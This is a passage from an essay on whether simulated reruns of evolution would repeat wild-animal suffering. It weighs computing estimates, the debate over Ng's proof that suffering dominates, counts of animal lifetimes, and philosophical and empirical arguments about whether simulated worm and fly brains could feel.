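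Bostrom left open whether anyone will run ancestor simulations. The second possibility in his argument is that hardly any advanced civilisation would, perhaps because it would find them boring or forbid them on ethical grounds. But he estimated that simulating the whole mental history of humanity would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations, at least 100,000 times fewer than the evolution anchor.

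An ancestor simulation needs less computing because it simulates only people in detail. Bostrom pointed out that the surroundings need only enough detail for the people inside not to notice anything wrong, so the computer can leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic things only when somebody looks at them. The same applies to most animals. A simulated farmer needs cows that behave like cows but can't check whether they have working brains, and the worms in the field can be left out until someone digs them up. The simulation also starts with humans already in place, so it doesn't need to repeat the 600 million years before them. Someone who wanted an ancestor simulation would be much less likely to produce a faithful rerun of evolution than someone who wanted to study it.

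### Finding out who else is out there

Finally, a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than humans at nearly everything, might have its own reasons to simulate evolution. In their 2017 paper *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor suggest that it might simulate the evolution of life on Earth to gather scientific information, or to estimate whether it should expect to meet other civilisations. They note that this could repeat the suffering of wild animals. Tomasik gives a similar example, in which a superintelligence simulates evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what sorts of aliens exist.

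A machine that expected to meet rivals would have practical reasons to learn what evolved species usually value, since it might have to trade with them or fight them. Some philosophers think this information could matter even if the other civilisations were too far away ever to make contact. On their view, an agent can sometimes have reason to cooperate with distant agents who think as it does, because its own choice is evidence about theirs. To cooperate, it would need some idea of what they want.

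Simulation might be the most direct way to find out, since Earth's history provides so little evidence of how often intelligence evolves. Reruns that fail to produce intelligence are useful for this purpose, though someone trying to build AI would want to avoid them. If one rerun in a thousand produces a civilisation, and the superintelligence wants to compare a hundred civilisations, it would need about 100,000 reruns. At 1.6 × 10^48 FLOP each, these would take the computer powered by the Sun about 5,000 years.

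The machine could probably learn much of this with less computation. If its aim were only to learn the values of civilisations, it could simulate a few thousand individuals of each intelligent species in detail and use rough statistics for the surrounding wildlife. But it would need to know roughly which species become intelligent, and it might have to run some detailed reruns to find out.

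## How much suffering did evolution contain, and how much would a copy contain?

An estimate of the suffering in a faithful rerun has to start with the animals that actually lived. Nobody knows how much they suffered, but biologists know roughly how many offspring animals have and what kills them. There are also rough counts of the animals alive at any moment, and a few writers have tried to work out from evolutionary theory whether suffering outweighs enjoyment.

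### Ten thousand eggs

A population of constant size has as many deaths as births. Animal Ethics' *Evolutionary reasons why suffering prevails in nature* explains that, on average, one offspring per parent survives to replace it in such a population, however many eggs the parent lays.

American bullfrogs lay 6,000 to 20,000 eggs at a time, according to *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (Horta 2010), which takes the figure from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. If each female lays 10,000 eggs in her lifetime and the population is stable, an average of two survive to breed and the other 9,998 die before breeding. If three survived, the population would grow by half each generation and be over 3,000 times as large after 20 generations.

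Many frogs die as eggs, before they have a working nervous system, and presumably feel nothing. Suppose that 1,000 hatch, that 998 die as tadpoles after ten days on average, and that the other two live for five years. The 998 tadpoles live for 9,980 days in total, and the two adults for about 3,650. The adults are 0.2 per cent of the animals that might have felt anything but account for 27 per cent of the time lived, so a claim that holds for most animals may not hold for most of the time that animals spend alive.

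More food does not change the death rate for long. The standard equation for the growth of a population is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of animals, r is the rate at which they multiply when nothing limits them, and K is the largest number the habitat can support. When N is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows at nearly its full rate. When N reaches K, the bracket is 0 and growth stops, but the frogs keep laying eggs, so nearly all the new tadpoles must die. If the pond's food supply doubles, K doubles, and for a few generations more tadpoles than usual grow up. Then the population reaches its new limit, with twice as many frogs and twice as many tadpoles dying each year.

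Apes, elephants and some birds have one or two young at a time, look after them, and lose far fewer of them than most animals do. Horta (2015) argues in *The Problem of Evil in Nature* that people get the wrong idea of wildlife because they picture the adults of species like these. Most invertebrates, fish and amphibians have many young and give them little or no care. The ocean sunfish may lay 300 million eggs at once. Biologists used to sort species into "r-selected" ones, which have many offspring, and "K-selected" ones, which have few and protect them. Many now find the division too crude, but Horta's argument depends only on the fact that most animals have far more young than can survive.

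### What kills them, and why it hurts

Predators and parasites are the most visible causes of death. In an 1860 letter, Charles Darwin wrote that he could not believe a kind and all-powerful God had purposely created the ichneumon wasps, whose larvae feed inside living caterpillars. Horta adds hunger, disease, cold, heat and accidents. These causes interact, since a starving animal takes more risks to find food and is easier to catch.

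Pain and fear are useful to an animal that can still get away. A lizard that felt nothing while something bit its leg would probably leave fewer offspring than one that pulled free. In *Was Evolution Worth It?*, the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane accepts this but points out that a great deal of pain does no good to the animal that feels it. He explains that selection depends on whether the capacity for pain helps animals reproduce on the whole. The same nerves keep firing when a predator already has the animal by the throat. Pain after an animal's last chance to breed has no effect on how many offspring it leaves, so selection does not tend to remove it. A mechanism that switched off only the useless pain would itself burden the animal, and selection would work against it. Kahane's most striking case is the salmon, assuming that fish feel pain. Few salmon survive to spawn, and most of those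 die soon afterward as their bodies collapse.

A simulation that kept the same selection pressures would tend to produce similar signals and similar deaths. In an essay on spreading life into space, Tomasik (2014) argued that predation, disease and early death would be common in any Darwinian ecosystem people created, including a virtual one whose animals had lifelike digital brains.

### Ng's proof and its mistake

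None of this settles whether animals suffer more than they enjoy, because they also eat, mate, play and lie in the sun. Ng's 1995 paper proposed a new science of wild animal welfare and argued that suffering exceeds enjoyment, a conclusion he called the "Buddhist Premise". He offered an informal argument from early death and a mathematical proof.

The proof treats feelings as incentives. Enjoyment encourages behaviour that helps an animal reproduce, and suffering discourages behaviour that hinders it. Both must use some of the animal's resources, such as energy or attention, or selection would have made them limitless. Ng assumed that doubling the resources less than doubles the feeling, and that suffering and enjoyment take about the same resources to produce.

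Write f(C) for the strength of feeling that a cost C produces. For every animal that succeeds in breeding, n fail. A successful animal pays C_E and enjoys f(C_E), while a failing one pays C_S and suffers f(C_S). Selection is supposed to make the gap between success and failure as wide as possible, which means maximising

f(C_E) + f(C_S)

within a fixed budget:

C_E + n × C_S = constant

The cost of suffering counts n times because n animals pay it. At the best division of the budget,

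f′(C_S) = n × f′(C_E)

where f′ is the extra feeling that a little more cost buys. With diminishing returns, this is possible only if C_S is smaller than C_E. Each failing animal therefore suffers less than each successful one enjoys, and the commoner failure is, the less each failing animal suffers compared with what a successful one enjoys.

The question is whether there are enough failing animals to make up for this. Ng believed he had proved that there always are. Zach Groff, then a doctoral student at Stanford, found a mistake in the proof, and he and Ng published the correction together as *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019). The reason it fails takes one more step. Since n equals f′(C_S) divided by f′(C_E), total suffering exceeds total enjoyment when

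f(C_S) × f′(C_S) > f(C_E) × f′(C_E)

Each side is half the slope of f² at that cost. Suffering is therefore certain to exceed enjoyment if the slope of f² falls as the cost rises, which is a stricter condition than the slope of f falling. The table shows three possible forms of f that meet Ng's original conditions, for a species in which nine animals fail for each one that succeeds.

| Feeling grows as | Suffering of one failing animal, compared with the enjoyment of one successful animal | Total suffering compared with total enjoyment |
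|---|---|---|
| the cube root of the cost | 1/3 | 3 times as much |
| the square root of the cost | 1/9 | the same |
| the cost to the power 2/3 | 1/81 | 1/9 as much |

Nobody knows which row, if any, is close to the truth for any animal. In a talk on the paper, Groff said that there is no obvious intuition about whether the squared function should flatten out, so the model leaves this completely uncertain.

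Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic f, on the grounds that people notice changes in proportion to what is already there and that happiness rises roughly with the logarithm of income. (Groff called these reasons very speculative.) With M as the budget for each animal and α as a constant that sets how much feeling a unit of cost buys, suffering exceeds enjoyment when

((αM + 1)(n + 1) / 2)^(n − 1) > n^n

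If αM is 1, enjoyment exceeds suffering, and raising the number of failures per success from two to nine widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.14 units per animal. If αM is 3, suffering exceeds enjoyment, and the same change widens the gap from 0.14 to 0.42. A higher death rate can therefore make the average life better or worse. Groff and Ng suggest that species with more intense experiences may experience more suffering than enjoyment, because they would have larger budgets, though Groff warned against reading much into M.

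The assumptions are open to doubt as well. Michelle Graham, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative who responded to Groff's talk, noted that evolution rarely optimises single traits, because it has to build on what each species inherited. The human spine, for example, is poorly suited to walking upright because our ancestors lived in trees. She also questioned the link between failing to breed and having a bad life. In ant colonies, only the queens reproduce, and it isn't obvious that all the other ants have bad lives.

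Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, concludes that we can learn little about the balance of happiness and suffering from the mathematics, and that people should either stay uncertain or study the lives of representative animals. Gloor rejects, for many kinds of animal experience, the "Evening Out Argument", which some people use to read the corrected model as good news. It holds that if suffering is very likely, selection must have made it mild. Kahane's point about dying is one reason to agree with Gloor. The model assumes that selection can reduce the pain of failure separately for each species, but an animal presumably dies with the same nerves it used to avoid injury. Veit and Browning (2021), in *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals*, also think that Ng's models had problems but that he was right to ask for a science of wild-animal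 welfare. They would extend existing animal welfare science, which already has methods, instead of founding a new discipline.

### The argument from early death

Ng's informal argument does not depend on the proof, and Horta has given the fullest version of that argument. Most sentient animals die soon after they become able to feel anything. They have little time for pleasure, and starving or being eaten is painful, so their lives contain more bad than good. Because these animals vastly outnumber the ones that grow up, Horta concludes that suffering far outweighs happiness in nature.

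He tests the argument on the Atlantic cod of the Gulf of Maine. He rounds their number to about a million and supposes that each lays 2 million eggs. He assumes that one egg in ten becomes a young fish, and gives a one in ten chance that young fish are sentient. If they are, he assumes each suffers for only ten seconds before it dies. That gives 200 billion seconds of expected suffering, or about 6,300 years, every time the cod spawn. Only the females lay eggs, so the figure should be about half that, or 3,200 years.

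Horta's deliberately cautious numbers give a large total, but it is small compared with the time adult cod spend alive. If the cod spawn once a year, the million adults live a combined million years between spawnings, and the suffering of the young lasts 0.3 per cent as long. If adult cod enjoy their lives on balance, the deaths of the young outweigh that enjoyment only if a second of dying is about 300 times as bad as an average second of adult life is good. That ratio falls to about five if we assume, less cautiously, that the young are certainly sentient and each suffers for a minute. Adult cod may also not enjoy their lives at all.

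Whether 300 seconds of mild contentment can make up for one second of being eaten is partly a question about values, as Tomasik said in a comment on Groff's announcement of the correction. He finds it obvious that suffering dominates in nature, because he believes that pleasure in some animals cannot outweigh extreme, unbearable suffering in others. He thought most disagreement about the balance comes from differences in moral values. He had never put much weight on Ng's proof or on theoretical reasons for expecting short-lived animals to feel less pain, although he had written about those reasons himself. He preferred to watch videos of animals and read about their lives, accepting that people who do this will tend to see human feelings in the animals.

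Kahane is more careful than Horta about what follows from early death. He writes that it shows that most sentient lives in the wild are bad, which is weaker than claiming that wildlife as a whole is bad. Short lives limit how much suffering each contains, and the lucky few who survive could in principle have wonderful lives. He doubts that they do, given the dangers adults face, and he adds the suffering from mass extinctions and from competition that many species lost. He thinks that if fish are sentient, the case that evolution has been bad on the whole is nearly conclusive. This seems too strong, because fish, as the cod example shows, are the clearest case of many early deaths that take up little time.

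Heather Browning and Walter Veit have proposed several arguments that wild animals might have good lives overall, and Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* cites these arguments as showing how much the subject needs empirical research. Horta himself grants several points that favour this view. Many animals die before they can feel anything, some die quickly, and others die young but live long enough to enjoy something first. Predation happens often in a population but rarely in any one animal's life. An animal's life before it is killed may be pleasant, or full of hunger and fear. Graham thinks there is very little data of any sort to check this.

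The number of writers who believe that suffering dominates is also weak evidence that it does. O'Brien (2024), a philosopher who argues that people concerned with the distant future should care about animals, assumes without argument that most wild animals have bad lives, and calls this view increasingly accepted. But Groff had the impression that people working at wild-animal charities had moderated their views. He also noticed that many works saying that suffering dominates cite Ng's 1995 paper, or several others that all cite it, so the apparent agreement partly traces back to a faulty proof.

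We therefore don't know whether suffering outweighed enjoyment, though the early-death argument gives some reason, not an overwhelming one, to think it did. It is much less doubtful that there was a great deal of suffering. As Groff said, anyone who thought so before the correction should still think so. That suffering would matter even if enjoyment outweighed it, just as people try to prevent famines even though human lives may be good on average.

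### Which animals can feel anything?

Sentience in mammals and birds is hardly controversial, and Kahane calls the case for fish robust. But frogs and fish are a tiny minority of animals, and most animals are worms, mites and insects.

Among small animals, the evidence of pain is strongest for some insects. In 2021 the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues reviewed the evidence on crabs, octopuses and their relatives for the British government, using eight criteria. Some concern anatomy, such as whether an animal has nerve cells that detect damage and whether these connect to brain regions that combine information. Others concern behaviour, such as whether it tends its wounds or will accept some harm for a large enough reward. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues applied the same criteria to insects in 2022. They found strong evidence of pain in adult flies, mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites,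 and substantial evidence in adult bees, ants, butterflies and grasshoppers. They found no good evidence against pain in any insect.

Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between heated and unheated feeders. The bees avoided the heated feeders when all the feeders held equally sweet sugar water, but used them more when the unheated ones held weaker sugar water. A simple reflex away from heat would not depend on the sweetness of the alternative, so the bees were probably weighing heat against sweetness in the brain. This does not prove that the heat felt bad. In the 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, a group of scientists and philosophers said there is at least a realistic possibility that all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, have conscious experience.

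The declaration does not name nematodes, and the evidence that they are sentient is weaker. *Caenorhabditis elegans* has nerve cells that detect damage, pulls back from heat and harsh touch, and can learn to avoid a smell. It also makes trade-offs. Dipon Ghosh and colleagues found in 2016 that worms deprived of food were more likely to cross a ring of concentrated sugar solution, which they normally avoid, to reach the smell of food. If an animal with 302 neurons can do this, then either trade-offs are poor evidence of sentience or nematodes are more likely to be sentient than most people suppose. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued the same year that insects have a simple kind of subjective experience, based on a brain that models where the animal is and what it needs, and that nematodes do not. A hungry ant or bee goes back to a place where it remembers finding food, whereas a hungry nematode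 just moves around more.

Most of the 10^19 "insects" in worldwide estimates are mites and springtails, so the evidence on insects applies to fewer animals than it seems to. Scientists have done little work on whether mites or springtails can suffer, and they have studied larvae less than adults.

### Counting animal time

The simplest measure of how much animal life a rerun contains is its total of organism-seconds. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive at a time go up to 10^22, which is far more than all other animals together. Over 500 million years, or 1.6 × 10^16 seconds, that comes to

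10^22 animals × 1.6 × 10^16 seconds = 1.6 × 10^38 organism-seconds

This is a high estimate. The census by Eukaryote Writes Blog found fewer than a tenth as many worms. The estimate also assumes that as many animals were alive 500 million years ago as now, which is doubtful because there were hardly any animals on land then.

Most of the total consists of worms, so it changes drastically when the count covers only animals that seem likelier to feel. The table uses 500 million years and present-day numbers throughout, except that mammals have only existed for about 200 million years. The row for all vertebrates uses the range O'Brien gives, which he calls conservative. (He notes that one group of small deep-sea fish, the bristlemouths, may by itself number in the quadrillions.)

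| Animals included | Alive at once | Organism-seconds in one run |
|---|---|---|
| All animals, high estimate | 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^38 |
| All animals, Eukaryote Writes Blog | 4 to 8 × 10^20 | 0.6 to 1.3 × 10^37 |
| Insects, mites and springtails | 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^35 |
| Fish, Eukaryote Writes Blog | up to 3 × 10^16 | up to 5 × 10^32 |
| Vertebrates, O'Brien | 10^13 to 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^29 to 1.6 × 10^31 |
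| Mammals | 10^11 to 10^12 | 6 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^27 |

The estimates span more than eleven orders of magnitude, and even the bottom row is far larger than the total for humans. If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 30 years each, all of human life comes to about 10^20 organism-seconds, one six-millionth of the lower estimate for mammals.

Kahane writes that quadrillions, perhaps quintillions, of sentient beings suffered over evolutionary history, and that the true number may be larger. If fish are sentient, it must be larger, because the highest estimate is that 3 × 10^16 fish are alive now, and about 33 complete replacements of that population would reach a quintillion (10^18).

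Another approach is to weight animals by their number of neurons. With 10^25 neurons alive at a time, 500 million years contain 5 × 10^33 neuron-years. A human brain has 8.6 × 10^10 neurons, so this equals about 6 × 10^22 human-brain years, or about 20 billion times the total years people have lived. Eukaryote Writes Blog gives lower totals for history of 10^32 to 7 × 10^32 neuron-years, or 1 × 10^21 to 8 × 10^21 human-brain years.

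Weighting animals by neurons makes vertebrates much more important. Fish are at most about three in a million of the 10^22 animals, while on Eukaryote Writes Blog's figures, vertebrates, nearly all of them fish, account for between a fiftieth and a half of all neuron-years. But no experiment shows that an animal with twice as many neurons suffers twice as much. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, most of them in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, and few people would conclude that its pain matters three times as much. Animals with small brains may also feel less than their neuron counts imply, or nothing at all.

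A person who is unsure which animals are sentient could multiply each group's total by the probability that its members can feel. Suppose the probability is one in two for soil arthropods and one in a thousand for nematodes, and that all sentient animals feel equally strongly. If there are 10^22 nematodes, the expected number of sentient nematodes is 10^19, twice the expected number of sentient arthropods. If there are about 6 × 10^20, which is nearer to the census, the expected number is 6 × 10^17, about an eighth of the figure for arthropods. Which animals matter most could therefore depend on how many worms are counted in soil samples, or on a guess about whether 302 neurons are enough for feeling.

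### From animal time to suffering

None of these totals measures suffering. Getting from one to the other would take at least three more quantities:

suffering = organism-seconds × chance that the animal can feel × share of its time spent suffering × average intensity

Organism-seconds are the only quantity here with estimates based on counts, and some of that time probably contains no experience. An insect spends part of its life as an egg, and when food runs short, a young *C. elegans* can enter a dormant stage that lasts for months. As an illustration, if insects, mites and springtails are all sentient, no other animals are, and each suffers for one second in every thousand, one run would contain 1.6 × 10^32 seconds of suffering, or about 5 × 10^24 years. If each suffers for one second in a million, the figure is a thousand times lower, and no evidence favors either fraction. Even if the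 right fraction were known, there would be no agreed way to compare a second of a mite's suffering with a second of a person's.

If most suffering happens around death, the number of deaths is a better guide than organism-seconds, but it depends heavily on how long animals live. Nematode lifespans range from 3 days to 15 years, according to Eukaryote Writes Blog. If the 10^22 animals lived 3 days on average, a run would contain about 6 × 10^32 deaths. If they lived 15 years, it would contain about 3 × 10^29, almost 2,000 times fewer, with the same number of organism-seconds. Neither count is clearly better, since an animal that starves over a week suffers mostly before it dies, and one that a fish swallows whole may hardly suffer.

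### One copy and a million

A faithful rerun of 500 million years would contain as much animal time as the original, whichever row of the table one uses, because the same animals would be alive for the same simulated time. Running it faster would not change the total, but would fit it into less real time. On the Sun-powered computer, each second of a three-week run would contain about 300 years of the Earth's animal life.

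The total would exceed natural history's only if somebody ran the simulation more than once. If one run in a thousand produced intelligence, each success would take an average of 1.6 × 10^41 organism-seconds at the high estimate. Someone who wanted to separate common outcomes from flukes might want a million runs. Those would contain 1.6 × 10^44 organism-seconds, as much as the Earth's present animals would live through in 500 trillion years, about 36,000 times the age of the universe.

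A million runs would also contain a million times the pleasure. Even if the average animal's life is only slightly good or slightly bad, the total would be a great deal of good or harm, so the uncertainty about the balance grows with the number of runs. In either case, the suffering of animals that starve or that parasites eat from the inside would be repeated a million times, provided that the simulated animals feel what the real ones did.

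## Would the simulated animals feel anything?

If the simulated animals feel nothing, a rerun would contain no suffering, even if it contained as many deaths as natural history. Whether they would feel anything depends partly on what feeling is, which philosophers dispute, and partly on how much of a real animal the program reproduces. Philosophers mostly argue about a perfect copy of a brain, but the animals in any feasible rerun would be much cruder. Someone sure that a perfect copy would feel pain could therefore still be unsure about these animals.

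### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists believe that a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that two systems with the same functional organisation "at a fine enough grain" have the same experiences, even if one is made of cells and the other of silicon. A system's functional organisation consists of its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which each one's state depends on the inputs and on the components' previous states. The grain is fine enough if it determines how the system would behave in any situation, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably enough for a brain. Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument rests on a similar assumption, with individual synapses as a sufficient level of detail.

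On this view, a program that copies a starving animal's brain closely enough contains something that suffers from hunger. Chalmers argues for the principle by showing what would follow if it were false:

1. Suppose that a silicon system could share your organisation exactly and feel nothing.
2. Imagine a surgeon who replaces one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every signal as the neuron did, then replaces a neighbouring one, and continues until only chips remain.
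3. You behave the same throughout, because each chip does the job of the neuron it replaced.
4. You have feelings at the start and the all-chip version has none, so your feelings must either vanish at some step or fade along the way.
5. If they vanish, a single neuron can switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
6. If they fade, there is somebody halfway, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims over the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but he really sees a tepid pink and feels the mildest twinge. He reasons perfectly well and is wrong about everything he experiences.

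Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he rejects the supposition, though he offers this as a plausibility argument and not a proof.

Step 6 is the weakest. Joe's chips guarantee that he will go on saying whatever he would have said without them, so his reports are no sign that his experience is intact. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, a book about how to treat beings that may have feelings, notes that anyone who thinks the material matters will expect Joe's reports to stay the same even if his experience does not. The mechanisms Joe uses to examine his own mind receive the same signals as before, so he could lose feelings without noticing. *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, shows another way to resist the argument, by holding that consciousness has vague boundaries and depends on patterns across the brain as a whole.

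The argument also applies less directly to animals. Joe's situation is strange because all his beliefs about his experiences are false. A fish probably has no such beliefs, so its pain could fade as chips replaced its neurons without making it wrong about anything. A functionalist can answer that whatever law connects organisation with feeling in people presumably covers fish too. That seems right, but the case for simulated fish then depends on the case for simulated people.

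### Storms, processors and living cells

The philosopher John Searle argued that a model of a mind is not a mind, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. On his view, a simulated injury hurts nobody. He also considered a program that copies every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man doing the same with water pipes, opening and closing valves according to a rule book, with one connection for each synapse, until correct answers in Chinese come out. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes reproduce the sequence of signals but lack the brain's "causal powers". He allowed that a machine or a Martian might have those powers, but denied that anything could get them merely by running a program. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2012) makes a similar objection to Chalmers in *The Causal Topography of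 Cognition*, arguing that a computer can simulate a furnace in every detail without heating the room.

Chalmers replies in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* by asking which properties survive when a system's pattern of causes and effects stays the same and everything else changes. Flying does not, because a grounded aeroplane can have the same pattern. Neither does digestion, because a gut with metal parts would break down no food, and presumably neither do wetness and heat. He argues that learning and perception do survive, because they are defined by their role in the whole system, and he uses the neuron-replacement argument to make the case for feelings. The blogger David Reichert adds in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument* that if functionalism is correct, it makes no difference whether a programmer or millions of years of evolution produced the relevant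 functions.

The storm example therefore shows that some properties don't carry over into a simulation, but not whether pain is one of them. Searle's pipe example is a little stronger, because most people share his reaction to it. Chalmers answers that 10^11 neurons produce experience even though that seems just as odd.

According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, whether simulated animals feel anything depends on the hardware running the simulation. The theory equates the amount of consciousness in a system with Φ (phi), a measure of how far its physical parts, taken together, influence one another in ways that the parts taken separately do not. An ordinary processor has the same circuits whether it is running a simulated mouse or a spreadsheet, and each transistor connects to only a few others, so supporters of the theory expect its Φ to be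 negligible whichever program it runs. A chip with circuits physically connected as neurons are might have a high Φ. If they are right, a rerun of evolution on ordinary computers would contain no suffering, but the same program might contain a great deal on brain-like hardware.

Functionalists can reply with the case of Joe. If the surgeon replaced his neurons with small ordinary computers, his Φ would fall while he went on behaving normally, so integrated information theory implies that somebody could stop being conscious without any change in behavior. Its supporters accept this, but it means that nothing the simulated animals did could confirm or refute what the theory implies about them.

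A third group of critics connects feeling with life. The neuroscientist Anil Seth traces feeling to the brain's work of keeping a body alive, so that hunger and fear reflect how the body is doing. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith emphasises what living cells physically do, including their metabolism and the electrical rhythms that spread through brain tissue. The essay *only what is alive can be conscious* argues that even a single neuron constantly regenerates itself and the conditions it needs to exist. It adds that engineers deliberately separate software from hardware, but evolution had no reason to do so, and a brain may therefore contain no separate program to copy.

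Functionalists answer that a cell's upkeep can matter to what an animal feels only by affecting something, and that a copy can include those effects. Chalmers argues similarly about glia, the brain's other main type of cell, which he would replace along with the neurons if they turned out to play a part. Animals in a faithful rerun would also have something at stake, because their energy reserves would run down and they would die if they failed to feed. Critics can answer that nothing inside the computer is really being kept alive, which brings the argument back to Searle's storm.

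Birch asks how small the scales are at which a system's workings matter to consciousness. He thinks that asking whether the material matters is too simple, because any physically possible change of material also changes how the system works at small scales. He considers it reasonable to believe either that small scales matter or that only the broad architecture does. Two leading theories of consciousness fit the second view, and neither requires sodium channels. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that broadcasts it to the systems for memory, evaluation and planning. In Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory, a brain is conscious of a perception when another process tags it as a reliable guide to the world at that moment.

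### Four grades of detail

Chalmers's principle covers only copies detailed enough to determine everything the animal would do. The compute estimates come from models that vary widely in detail, so a functionalist needs to know something different about each.

The method that needs the least computation scores candidates without simulating an animal. In the program that evolves a row of eight 1s, nothing inside a row could function as pain, because only the program that sorts the rows uses the low score. A functionalist would need to know whether a candidate contains states that work as suffering does, marking something as bad while the candidate is running and changing what it does next. Larger candidates might contain such states without anyone intending it. A working group that included Birch found no obvious technical barrier to building a minimal global workspace in software, and Lau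 accepts that his theory implies that very simple programs may be conscious. Birch adds that suffering would also require some way of evaluating things as good or bad.

A simulated brain made of simple neurons keeps the wiring and the timing of the pulses but leaves out the chemistry. If functionalism is right, whether such a brain could feel anything depends on whether pulses alone capture enough detail, and for worms they probably don't. Stephen Larson, who co-founded a project to simulate the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, pointed out in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* that almost none of its neurons fire pulses. They signal with smaller changes in voltage, which a simulated neuron that can only fire or stay silent cannot reproduce.

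The Hodgkin-Huxley model follows those smaller changes, but its basic form gives each neuron a single voltage. Birch describes how a worm steers towards a smell with the help of one neuron, in which one stretch of fibre tracks the position of the swinging head and another tracks the strength of the smell. Reproducing that takes a multicompartment model, which gives different parts of a neuron their own voltages. The electrical equations also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond, unless the programmer adds them. A functionalist needs to know whether this chemistry helps to make a state feel bad or only adjusts its strength. Morphine works by acting on the same receptors as the brain's own painkillers, so a model without that chemistry could reproduce pain signals but not the brain's way of relieving them.

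A molecular model would include the animals' hormones, their natural painkillers and the upkeep of every cell. The functionalist case would then depend only on whether its principle is true. Searle's and Tononi's objections would still apply, because the program would run on an ordinary computer.

All this would be enough if the programmer were copying particular animals. In a rerun, however, selection builds brains from whatever the simulated neurons can do. It would favour an internal alarm for the same reasons it favoured pain in nature, whether or not the alarm used the same chemicals as ours. Something that does the job of pain could therefore evolve from very simple neurons, and a functionalist would have to decide whether doing the job in that way is enough for the animal to feel pain.

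The more detail a rerun keeps, the harder it is to doubt that its animals feel, and the less likely anyone is to run it. At the low-detail end, programmers already evolve candidates against a score. On all the world's AI chips, the reduced rerun with a million mouse-sized brains would take roughly 2,000 years with simple neurons, not counting the computation for the surroundings, and about 2.5 million years with more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. At the molecular level, a computer that used the Sun's whole output could run at most ten billion worms at normal speed, about as many as live under 5,000 square metres of ground.

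### What the worm and fly models reproduce

Attempts to copy real nervous systems give some evidence about how much detail a simulation needs to reproduce behaviour. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* since the 1980s, and Larson's project, OpenWorm, has been trying to simulate the whole system since 2011. In 2014 the team connected an early version to a Lego robot. Touching the robot's nose stopped it, touching its front or back made it reverse or advance, and stimulating its food sensor made it move forward, although nobody had programmed any of these responses.

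No full simulation of the worm has followed. Larson said in 2019 and 2020 that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. A very simple network could make a model worm crawl forwards, but it needed retraining to crawl backwards. He doubted that very simple neurons would ever be enough. BAAIWorm, a more detailed model that appeared in 2024, reproduced the zigzag path that worms take towards food. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), it still models only one kind of behaviour, not the whole nervous system.

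Accurate wiring seems to have mattered more than realistic neurons in modelling how the fly brain controls feeding and grooming. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes two early models that covered about 15 per cent of the fly's neurons and guessed at many of the connections. One used simple neurons and the other used more realistic Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, and both had limited success in predicting what particular neurons would do. In 2024, a group with a nearly complete wiring diagram published a model of 127,400 simple neurons. Experimenters tested 164 of its predictions, mostly about these behaviours, and 91 per cent agreed with the results.

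The latest work adds the nerve cord and a body. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple neurons. They did no training and kept the settings of the earlier brain model. They put the network in a simulated body and released it in nine arenas with 32 sources of odour behind walls, and it reached 95 per cent of the sources. It reached 18 per cent when they shuffled the wiring so that each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners, and 2 per cent when they replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off. When they weakened certain synapses under the control of dopamine signals, as happens when a real fly learns, the simulated fly avoided an odour it had previously approached.

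The failures are as informative. Before putting the network in a body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known roles, and only seven passed outright. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump did not activate the jump muscle's neuron until they added an electrical connection that the wiring map lacks. In the part of the brain that stores memories of smells, 68 per cent of the cells responded to an odour, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly, until they cut the strength of one type of synapse to 15 per cent. The network also depends on written rules to turn its activity into steps. (A fly network can learn to control a body directly, as in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), but then some of the skill comes from the training.)

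None of the 15 pathways carries signals of heat or injury, so the results provide no direct evidence about pain, but they do suggest what the simple neurons leave out. The 2024 model had no neuromodulation and no internal states such as hunger. A thirsty fly extends its mouthparts when it tastes water, but in the newer network water alone has no effect on the neuron responsible for this movement. If a fly can suffer from thirst, neither model could reproduce that suffering.

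These networks reproduce only some of a fly's behaviour, so they don't meet Chalmers's condition. But they take very little computing power to run. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a fly network of 166,700 neurons on a single programmable chip. Anyone who could add the missing states to a network that size could simulate a great many flies.

### Evolved pain and a chatbot's complaint

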